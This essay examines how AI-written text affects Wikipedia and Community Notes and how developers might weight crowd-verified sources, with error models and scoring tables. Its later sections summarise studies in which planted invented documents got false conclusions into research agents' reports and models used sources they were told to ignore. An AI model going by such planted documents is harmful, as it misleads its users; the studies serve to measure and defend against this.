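There is much less evidence that chatbots have driven away volunteers. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) analysed English Wikipedia's edits from 2001 to July 2025. The number of people editing articles each month has fallen by about 69%, but most of that decline came before ChatGPT, so chatbots can't be the main cause. The most active 1% of editors now do a larger share of the work in most areas of the site.

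When ChatGPT came out, edits to the pages where volunteers make and discuss policy dropped by 22% to 25% relative to edits to articles, but the longer-term trend did not change. A fall that affected both kinds of edits equally would not show up in this comparison, so it can't rule out damage. The data also end before the worst of the traffic losses could have had much effect on recruitment.

Stack Overflow was probably more vulnerable than Wikipedia because programmers went there to get answers, which a chatbot gives faster. Someone who edits a Wikipedia article about a local church usually knows the subject already and wants to share it. This makes a sudden collapse of Wikipedia unlikely, but it doesn't bring in new editors from among people who never visit the site.

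### A toy model of copied errors

A simple formula can show when copied errors stay rare and when they build up. Suppose that editors rewrite an encyclopedia in rounds. People write part of each new version from original sources, and AI writes the rest from the previous version. The share of claims that are wrong in the next round is

*e*<sub>next</sub> = (1 − *a*)*h* + *a*(1 − *c*)(*e* + *m*).

Here *a* is the share of text that AI writes, *h* is the error rate in human text, *e* is the current error rate, *m* is the new error that AI adds, and *c* is the share of errors in AI text that reviewers catch. The first part of the formula is the contribution of human writers. The second part covers the errors that AI text inherits or adds and that reviewers miss.

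Take *h* = 2% and *m* = 3%, and start with an error rate of 2%:

| Round | AI writes 25%, reviewers catch 50% | AI writes 75%, reviewers catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 2.1% | 7.0% |
| Eventually | 2.1% | 7.8% |

The final figures come from setting *e*<sub>next</sub> equal to *e*, which gives

*e* = ((1 − *a*)*h* + *a*(1 − *c*)*m*) / (1 − *a*(1 − *c*)).

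The error rate levels off in both cases because people keep adding text that doesn't depend on the previous version. AI makes the text worse if *c*, the share of its errors that reviewers catch, is below *m* / (*m* + *h*), which is 60% in this example, and better if *c* is above it. The amount of AI text affects only the size of the effect. If AI wrote 75% of the text and reviewers caught 80% of its errors, the error rate would settle at 1.1%, lower than if people had written everything.

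That last result makes AI look slightly better than it should, because the reviewers could have spent the same time checking human text. The formula also treats *c* as fixed, although reviewers can read only so much. Suppose they catch half the errors when AI writes 25% of the text, and then AI's share triples. If they can check only as much as before, they will catch about 17%, and the error rate will settle at 6.3%. If they could keep catching half, it would settle at 2.6%. Most of the harm in this example therefore comes from reviewers falling behind rather than from the extra AI text itself.

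The value of *m* also makes a large difference. Wiki Education's findings suggest that 3% may be far too low for text pasted from a chatbot without checking. If *m* is 30%, the milder case in the table settles at 6.0% instead of 2.1%, and reviewers have to catch about 94% of AI errors for AI to do no harm. But if AI writes only 5% of the text and reviewers catch half of its errors, an *m* of 30% raises the overall rate only to 2.7%. At the shares measured on English Wikipedia in 2024, AI would hardly affect the average article, but an AI-written article might badly mislead its readers.

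Real articles change more slowly than the formula assumes. Most of the text survives from one month to the next, and volunteers keep correcting it. The formula is therefore better for comparing policies than for predicting Wikipedia's error rate.

Its worst case resembles model collapse, the gradual decline of models that learn from other models' output. If AI writes everything and nobody checks it, the formula becomes *e*<sub>next</sub> = *e* + *m*, so the error rate rises by three percentage points every round. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on text from Wikipedia, then trained each successor on its predecessor's output. The models got steadily worse. In model collapse, rare material generally disappears first, which is a particular concern for an encyclopedia because its articles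 on obscure subjects are part of its value to a model. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in every round, the decline was minor.

Critics object that developers don't throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that models deteriorated when AI text replaced the earlier data, but that errors stayed within limits when AI text was added to it. The two results are compatible because in both, human text prevents the collapse. AI-written text can also be useful. Olmo 3's developers found that AI-written reading-comprehension exercises raised the model's test scores.

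A developer who keeps old snapshots is therefore unlikely to see total collapse. Olmo 3's March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, made four months after ChatGPT appeared, should contain very little AI text, but it lacks later corrections. Keeping the old copy and adding newer text that people have checked would be better than using either alone. Neither approach removes a plausible false date, which can remain in a model that shows no sign of collapse.

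### Where AI improves the crowd's work

Community Notes provides the best test of AI drafts that people must approve. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built an AI note writer and ran it on X for three months. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which the researchers compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters could see which notes AI had written.

Of the AI notes, 13.1% appeared, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. But X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so the AI notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. The scoring penalises notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker used only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18). Raters were also less likely to reject them outright.

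On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes, but by different margins. According to the published model, a rater in the centre or at −0.5, on the left, rated them about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. A rater at 0.5, on the right, rated them only 0.01 higher. Since a bridging algorithm needs support from both sides, AI notes may gain less from their popularity than the average suggests. Their advantage was largest on subjects such as health, where good sources exist, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

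These are ratings of helpfulness, so they don't establish that the AI notes were more accurate. That distinction matters more with X's own AI note writer, because one of its models has extra training on Community Notes data and other parts of the system predict which notes raters will like. Such a system will learn to be accurate if raters reward accuracy, but it will also learn any mistake that raters on both sides share. A developer who later trains a model on these notes will be training it partly on Grok's output, with human raters as the only outside check.

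The AI writer uses raters' time well. Miller and colleagues at X report that their AI writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of all ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had only AI-written ones, and some of those posts would otherwise have had no correction.

They describe AI notes as an addition to human ones, but their figures suggest that fewer human notes are now displayed. The number of notes displayed each day rose by 86% between September 2025, just before AI writers arrived, and September 2026. If X's writer still supplied 52% of them, as it did in June, everyone else supplied about 89 notes for every 100 displayed a year earlier. People may be writing less because an AI note is often there first, although interest could also have declined for other reasons. If they stop writing altogether, they may lose the habit of researching claims, which they need to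 judge the AI's notes.

In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026). This lets people correct a draft instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

Wikipedia has tested similar arrangements on small tasks. In a trial on its Android app, a model proposed one-line descriptions of articles. Editors published 2,125 of them and rejected 2,363, according to *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (2026). The high rejection rate is encouraging in one way, because it suggests that editors were reading the proposals. Descriptions are short enough to check at a glance, which helps.

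AI may be most useful for finding errors. Researchers have built prototypes that look for contradictions between articles, help editors identify vandalism and test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it. Testing sources could deal with the main fault that Wiki Education found. A tool that checked every footnote would still make mistakes, but it could give reviewers a short list of suspicious sentences. In the toy model, such a tool would raise *c*, and it would also work on text written by humans.

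In 87% of 102 survey responses, students in Wiki Education's programmes also said AI had helped with research tasks such as finding sources or gaps in an article. None of them reported using it to draft text, though the sample was small and informal. Wiki Education recommends this division of work, with AI helping to find material and people reading the sources and writing the article.

### Comparing the remedies

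| Remedy | Main benefit | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing AI edits | Reviewers and developers can find the text | Contributors who hide their use of AI |
| Limiting volume | Reviewers have time to catch up | Errors in the text that still gets through |
| Checking claims against sources | Fewer errors for models to copy | Sources that are themselves wrong |
| Charging AI companies for access | Money for servers and staff | The shortage of volunteers |
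| Crediting the source in answers | Some readers return to the site | Readers who don't follow the link |

Disclosure takes little effort and makes the other measures easier. Because WikiVault labels its edits, Korean editors could list the unreviewed ones and decide that a limit was needed. But disclosure depends on honesty, and an outright ban gives people who use AI anyway a reason to hide it. The Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to make their agents easy for site owners to identify, which would be fairer than leaving volunteers to guess.

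Detectors can find some undisclosed AI text. Wiki Education uses the detector Pangram to decide what staff should check, then asks the student to show where each claim appears in its source. Based on earlier terms, it had projected that about 25% of participants would add AI text to articles in autumn 2025, but only 5% did. Because the 25% was a projection, some of the difference may have had causes other than these checks. The approach is still sensible, because students can keep wrongly flagged text by showing that it is accurate.

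Daily limits work best when they depend on quality. X sets an AI writer's limit by its hit rate, which is the share of its recent notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. An AI writer can submit 50 notes a day if its hit rate is 10%, and up to 500 if it is 20%. Korean Wikipedia's daily limit controls the amount of work but doesn't reward care. A Wikipedia edition could raise an editor's limit as other people approved that editor's earlier translations, which would give everyone a reason to clear the backlog.

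AI companies that pay for Wikimedia Enterprise help cover the cost of the traffic they create. The money can pay for engineers and better tools, but Wikipedia depends on unpaid volunteers to judge its articles. A visible link crediting Wikipedia in a chatbot's answer might bring in some of those volunteers. Reeves and colleagues cite research that found a significant relationship between the numbers of readers and contributors, though this doesn't prove that extra readers would become editors.

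A developer can help most by checking claims against their sources before using the text, which works whether a person or an AI wrote it. Developers who find errors should report them on the article's talk page so that volunteers can correct the article and other models can benefit.

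## Setting the weight of a crowd-verified source

No developer can check every claim in English Wikipedia's seven million articles against its source, so developers have to decide how far to trust pages that nobody on their team has read.

### Four policies

In an Associated Press interview carried by LexisNexis, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales said he was happy for AI models to train on Wikipedia because its text is "human curated", and he did not much like the idea of an AI trained only on X. AI Alliance's *Open Trusted Wikimedia Datasets* also stresses human moderation and community oversight. Wikimedia sells access to its data, so it isn't a neutral judge. But there is a strong case for weighting Wikipedia heavily, because outsiders can see its faults more easily than those of most other sources. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* reports that more than 604,000 pages had a "citation needed" tag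 in June 2025. By contrast, one journal article stood for 19 years before its author admitted the study had never taken place.

A developer can infer little about a particular Wikipedia article from the quality of the average one. An article about an invented war stayed up from 2007 to 2012, and one about an invented Aboriginal god stayed up for nine years. Amy Bruckman, who wrote a book on whether to believe Wikipedia, thinks it is sometimes the most reliable publication ever created and sometimes not reliable at all, depending on how many people read the page. If models depend on Wikipedia most for obscure subjects, giving every page a high weight means they rely most heavily on the pages volunteers have checked least.

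ADL said in its first report that search engines and language models must "deprioritize" Wikipedia's content on Jews, Israel and the Middle East conflict until Wikipedia does more about bias. It also said they should avoid citing Wikipedia and direct users to more reputable sources, according to Jewish Insider (2025). The best argument for this policy is that campaigns tend to target contested subjects, many of which have plenty of other good sources, so a developer who lowers Wikipedia's weight there may lose little. This argument holds whether or not ADL was right about the 30 editors it accused. Wikipedia's editors treat ADL the same way, distrusting it on the conflict but rating it generally reliable on other topics, according to WebJosh's *The ADL says Wikipedia contains antisemitic bias*.

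Giving less weight to pages on contested subjects requires somebody to decide which subjects are contested, and the people most eager to decide are often parties to the dispute. It also discounts the work of careful editors as much as that of partisan ones, and the model may learn the subject from a worse source. Daniel Kelley of ADL asked for less weight only on "unvetted" content, according to the group's press release. That is a better policy because it would let a developer keep full weight on pages that somebody has checked.

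Writing guides from Harvard and Purdue universities tell students to use Wikipedia as an index, by reading and citing the works in its footnotes. A model that did this would avoid any mistakes editors made in summarising those works, and its users could check the answer against a named newspaper or journal. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* objects that Wikipedia's value lies in its synthesis, and that taking the references without credit borders on plagiarism. The more serious problem for a developer is that a model that reads only the works an editor chose to cite will pick up the editor's slant.

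The index policy also relies on models reading sources properly. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models on research tasks and found that deeper searches made the cited claims less accurate, though the links still worked and were relevant. An answer could therefore look well sourced and still misreport its sources.

A developer could also balance Wikipedia with rival reference works. Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, later started a competing encyclopedia, Citizendium, and said in 2021 that Wikipedia mainly reflects the establishment's viewpoint. Rivals are useful because their editors make mistakes for different reasons. If Britannica's paid staff and Wikipedia's volunteers agree, that is better evidence than either work alone, provided neither copied the other. But Britannica has no article on most of the obscure subjects where a second opinion would help most, and Grokipedia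 takes much of its text from Wikipedia. When two works disagree and one is wrong, giving both equal space misleads the reader.

These policies conflict only if a developer has to apply one of them to the whole encyclopedia. It makes more sense to give heavy weight to a chemistry article that many editors watch, and to use a disputed paragraph about a war mainly as a list of sources.

### What developers disclose about their own weights

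Developers already set such weights, but most don't publish them. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The official template calls for large companies to list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Five days later, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the websites it crawls. AIAL, a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, graded most of the summaries C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. It based the grades on the method in Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz's *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026).

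OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* names only Common Crawl in its list of large public datasets. It describes the others by category, such as "reference materials", which may well include Wikipedia. Even a complete summary would not reveal Wikipedia's weight. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* explains that under the template, providers report whether they used a type of source but not how much. California has a similar law, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave only broad descriptions in their first filings.

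In January 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise announced Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as partners. We know from this that they have access to its data, but not how heavily they rely on it. Developers would need to give several figures to disclose this fully, because they use Wikimedia text at several stages. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) describes its use in the main training run, in later training and in tests of finished models. A test built from Wikipedia rewards a model for agreeing with Wikipedia, even where Wikipedia is wrong.

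The EU and California summaries cover training data but not how a chatbot ranks the pages it finds in a search, so outsiders have to learn about the ranking from experiments.

### Which sources models prefer

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact, such as the nationality of a fictional person, and attributed each table to an invented source. Eleven of the models preferred both government bodies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

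Repeating the less trusted table reversed this preference. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, even though both copies named the same user. When a single table named two users who agreed, the models still favoured the government's, which suggests they were responding to the repeated text rather than the number of supporters. Telling the models to ignore repetition usually wasn't enough. Extra training of one small model, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect by up to 79%. The tests used multiple-choice questions and gave the models no chance to reason first, so newer chatbots may do better.

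Models' preferences among sources can be sensible. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) tested models on papers that differed only in the journal or conference named, in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health, but 19% of the time for papers on computer vision. Prompts telling models to disregard the source had little effect, however. The form of the name could also matter. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% when given its handle on X.

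Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, studied 12 models that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. They compared pairs of results that differed by one in how many of the user's requirements they met, counting only cases where the model chose one result and not the other. At the median, the model chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a site the model preferred and the better one came from a site it tended to avoid. With the sites reversed, it chose the worse result 2% of the time.

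They also found that training can create such a preference. If one site supplies the better result more often in the training examples, the model learns to use the site's name as a sign of the better result. A model could learn to rely on Wikipedia's name in the same way, since Wikipedia is usually right. It would then also rely on pages that somebody has distorted.

A model can recognise a bad source and still use it. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) gave models invented documents in the style of various sites and told the models to ignore untrustworthy sources. When the only answer was in a document styled as 4chan, an unmoderated forum, OpenAI's o3 still answered 99% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 37% of the time. In another test, Gemini labelled a piece of fan fiction as a non-factual source, then included the story's invented grant programme in its summary.

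The models did better when they could choose a reliable source instead. When Wikipedia and Reddit gave different figures, o3 failed to give Wikipedia's figure in 3.5% of answers. Gemini failed in 29%, compared with 8% when Britannica replaced Wikipedia. This may mean Gemini gave Wikipedia less weight than Britannica, but the test also counted "I don't know" as a failure, which Gemini often answered.

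Those models are now old, but a newer experiment found a similar weakness in AI agents that write research reports. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, added invented documents to the material that the agents could retrieve. A single document got its false conclusion into 54.7% of reports on average, compared with none without it. Three documents raised this only to 61%. Documents that looked like academic papers succeeded most often (61%) and social media posts least often (37.5%). Five models with web access had already classed all of these documents as misleading, partly because the researchers kept only documents that all five rejected. Even so, the result shows that a model can detect a falsehood when asked and still repeat it in a long report.

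Asking the agents to verify evidence helped, but 37% to 57% of reports still adopted the false conclusion in the framework where the researchers tested this. Timing mattered more, with 85.5% of reports adopting the conclusion when the document arrived just before the agent wrote its report. A developer should therefore check claims again at that stage.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that supporting evidence raised models' confidence but conflicting evidence had no significant effect on it. These results are a good reason not to let the model weigh sources. A developer can instead estimate how much each source should count and do the calculation outside the model.

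### How much one page should change our mind

Suppose a claim appears on a page 97% of the time when it is true and 3% of the time when it is false. Seeing the claim there multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. If the odds were even before, the claim is now 97% likely to be true.

Now suppose there is also a chance *c* that somebody has captured the page and would state the claim whether or not it is true. The factor becomes

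(*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.97) / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.03).

| Chance of capture | Factor | Probability, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 32 | 97% |
| 1% | 24 | 96% |
| 5% | 12 | 93% |
| 10% | 7.7 | 88% |
| 30% | 3.0 | 75% |

If the chance of capture is *c*, the page can multiply the odds by at most 1/*c*. With a 30% chance of capture, that limit is about 3.3, even if the page's honest editors never make a mistake. A developer who suspects capture therefore learns little from evidence that Wikipedia is accurate on average, and much more from finding out who controls this page.

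The risk also depends on the claim. People who capture an article about a war may not care about the date it began. A claim that they would want to remove keeps the full factor of 32, because they would have removed it if they had captured the page. An admission that embarrasses the side whose supporters dominate the page is therefore better evidence than a claim that flatters that side.

Nobody can measure *c* directly, and the known campaigns are too unrepresentative to estimate it from. A developer can still try several values. If the decision is the same at 1% and 10%, the developer doesn't need a more precise estimate.

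### Why ten sources can count as two

Confirmation by other sources helps only if they could have disagreed. If *n* sources are equally reliable and the correlation between the errors of any two is *r*, the formula used earlier for repeated answers applies, and they contain about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent sources. For ten sources with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more sources of the same kind could never take it above 2. The formula describes averages of measurements, so it is only a rough guide for claims that are either true or false.

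If each source alone would multiply the odds by 3, ten independent sources would multiply them by about 59,000, but ten that count as only 1.8 independent sources would multiply them by about 7.

A Community Note and the Wikipedia article it cites are correlated sources. If raters open the link, see that the article supports the note and rate the note helpful, they have confirmed only that the note reports the article correctly. If the article is wrong, the note is wrong too. A developer should count the two as one source unless the note also cites another source or the raters checked the claim independently. The same goes for a news site that copied the claim from Wikipedia.

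Finding out which sources copied which is worthwhile. Imagine ten sources: a Wikipedia article, five sites that copied it, a note that cites it, and three newspapers whose reporters investigated separately. If the first seven always share their errors and the newspapers share none, the average correlation is 0.47, and the formula gives 1.9 independent sources. But if the developer knows to count the seven as one source, the total is four. Giving all ten equal weight would let the seven outweigh the newspapers.

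Models won't reliably do this sorting, given how strongly repetition affected them in the tests by Schuster and colleagues. A developer can give the model one copy of the text, followed by a list of the sites that published it, since naming two users above one table had little effect in those tests. The developer should include separate reporting in full, because it may contain facts missing from the copied text.

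### Scoring a page

To use this arithmetic on millions of pages, a developer needs a quick estimate of the risk of capture. One simple scheme gives a page between zero and two points for each of five features:

| Feature | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Few people would gain from a false version | A company, product or living person | A war, an election or disputed national history |
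| Language edition | Many active editors from different places | Few active editors | Signs that a small group controls the administrators |
| Stability | The claim has survived while many people read and edited the page | Recent, or on a page few people read | Editors keep removing and restoring it |
| Authorship | Many people wrote the text | One or two wrote most of it | A small group wrote most of it and reverts others |
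| Source quality | A good source supports the claim | Nobody has checked the source | The source doesn't support the claim, or copied it from Wikipedia |

The developer could start by treating 0 to 2 points as a 1% chance of capture, 3 to 5 as 10%, and 6 or more as 30%. These figures are guesses, so people with different views should check several hundred random claims from each score range against outside sources, and the developer should change the percentages if the error rates don't fit. Some features also need to override the total. For example, a claim that its source doesn't support should fail even if the page scores well on everything else.

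The scores should apply to individual claims where possible, because one article can contain both settled facts and bitter disputes. A page may also be quiet because opponents were not free to edit it, as happened on Croatian Wikipedia, so long survival should get zero points only if they were.

The language edition of Wikipedia matters even when a claim is uncontroversial. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), one Icelandic reviewer complained that editors of the Icelandic Wikipedia don't always check its sources well. Another objected to citations of Wikipedia in other languages, because the editions don't always contain the same information. These are individual opinions, not measured error rates, but they are good reasons to score each edition separately.

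The same score should lead to different weights for different uses:

| Points | Training | Retrieval | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Repeat the text if tests show that this helps | The page can settle an ordinary question | Use the verdict, with a small allowance for error |
| 3–5 | Use the text once | Look for an independent source | Use the verdict as a probability |
| 6–10 | Use the text once, without the disputed claims | Use the page to find sources and describe the dispute | Don't use it |

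Caution about individual claims matters most in training, because volunteers can't correct what a model has already learned. But removing whole articles on contested subjects would often be a mistake, since the model would then learn about those subjects from the rest of the web.

### When to report a dispute

A chatbot that describes every claim as disputed is useless, while one that always gives a verdict will sometimes mislead people badly. If a wrong verdict does 20 times as much harm as an unnecessary "sources disagree", the chatbot should give a verdict only when it is more than about 95% likely to be right, the point at which the expected harms are equal. If a wrong verdict is 100 times as harmful, as it might be for the dose of a medicine, the threshold is about 99%.

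A claim below the threshold isn't necessarily disputed. When independent sources disagree, the chatbot should report the dispute and say who claims what. When there is too little evidence, it should say that instead. Arguments among editors aren't a reliable guide to which case applies, because editors may quarrel over a sentence that every serious source supports and never question one that rests on a single poor source.

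### Three applications

Suppose a widely read English article gives the boiling point of a common solvent. Nobody gains much from changing the figure, many people have edited the page, and the footnote leads to a standard handbook that supports it. The claim scores zero, so the factor is 24. If the model initially gave the figure an 80% probability, the odds go from 4:1 to about 98:1, or 99%. The chatbot can state the figure as a fact. Someone may still have changed a digit recently, so the developer should compare the figure with an older version of the page.

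In another example, an English article about a current war states that one side shelled a hospital. The topic scores two points, and constant reverts add two more. One editor wrote most of the paragraph, and nobody has checked its source, which brings the total to six. From even odds, the article raises the probability that the claim is true to only 75%. The chatbot should look further, and if it finds nothing better, it should attribute the accusation to whoever made it.

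If two newspapers with their own reporters at the scene support the claim, and each multiplies the odds by 5, the odds rise to 3 × 5 × 5, or 75 to 1. The claim is now almost 99% likely, so the chatbot can state it even if editors are still disputing the paragraph. The date the war began may score only two points, both for the topic, and doesn't need this confirmation.

A Community Note needs a different starting point, because raters judge helpfulness as well as accuracy. Suppose a displayed note says that a photo presented as being from this week is from 2019. In the earlier invented example, both camps endorsed 45% of accurate notes and 6% of false ones, so an accurate note was 7.5 times as likely as a false one to be displayed. If there is also a 5% chance that accounts under common control get a note displayed whether or not it is accurate, that ratio falls to about 4.5. If half of such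 notes are accurate before any rating, the displayed note is about 82% likely to be accurate.

The chatbot should therefore open the link before repeating the correction. If the link leads to a 2019 news page with the same photo, and the date is genuine, that settles the question and the ratings hardly matter. If it leads to a Wikipedia article, the developer should score the article and treat the note and the article as one source. Once the note's status has locked, a developer who uses it as a training label should treat it as 82% likely to be accurate.

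### How weighting goes wrong

A scoring scheme can penalise subjects because people attack them. If vandals keep deleting accurate paragraphs about a persecuted minority, and volunteers keep restoring them, a program that counts reverts will rate the article as unstable. The model will then learn less from a page that its editors have defended successfully. The developer should check whether the same text comes back after each attack and whether good sources support it. This still requires judgement, because a group that controls a page will also restore its preferred text every time.

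Attackers can also use the score to stop a chatbot from stating a true claim. Suppose the mining company's waste in the earlier example did poison the river. The article scores one point for its topic and one because nobody has checked the source, so from even odds the claim is 96% likely to be true and passes the 95% threshold. If the company pays someone to keep deleting the sentence, editors may restore it every time, but the page still gets two more points for instability. The estimated chance of capture rises to 10%, the claim's probability falls to 88%, and the chatbot stops stating it, although the sentence is still on Wikipedia.

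A developer can make this harder by ignoring reverts from accounts with little history on other subjects, and by having a person check the source before a page's weight is lowered. Limiting how fast a score can change would also help, although it would delay the response to a real takeover. Publishing the rules gives attackers some help, as it does with Community Notes, but if the rules are secret, outsiders can't discover that the system is giving accurate pages too little weight.

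The developer's bias is harder to notice. Someone has to decide which subjects are contested and which newspapers are good, and using a model to decide doesn't make the choice neutral. Khan and colleagues found that source preferences help explain why models had seemed to favour left-leaning news. If such a model grades the footnotes, its preferences will affect what looks like an objective measure of quality. Wikipedia's list of reliable sources isn't a neutral substitute, because a captured edition can give good ratings to newspapers that support its version of events. Government sources don't solve the problem either, because interest groups can capture institutions too, as Schuster and colleagues point out, although they consider trust in institutions generally good.

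Judging the text and the source separately can reduce the problem. A model can first check whether a passage supports a claim without seeing its source, and the developer can then add the source's weight openly. Song and colleagues found in their study of web searches that hiding the source weakened models' preferences, though a model may still recognize a source by its style. The developer should also have people who disagree about politics choose articles slanted in opposite directions, and test the scheme on them. If the scheme lowers the weight of one side's errors more than the other's, the developer should change the rules before using them.
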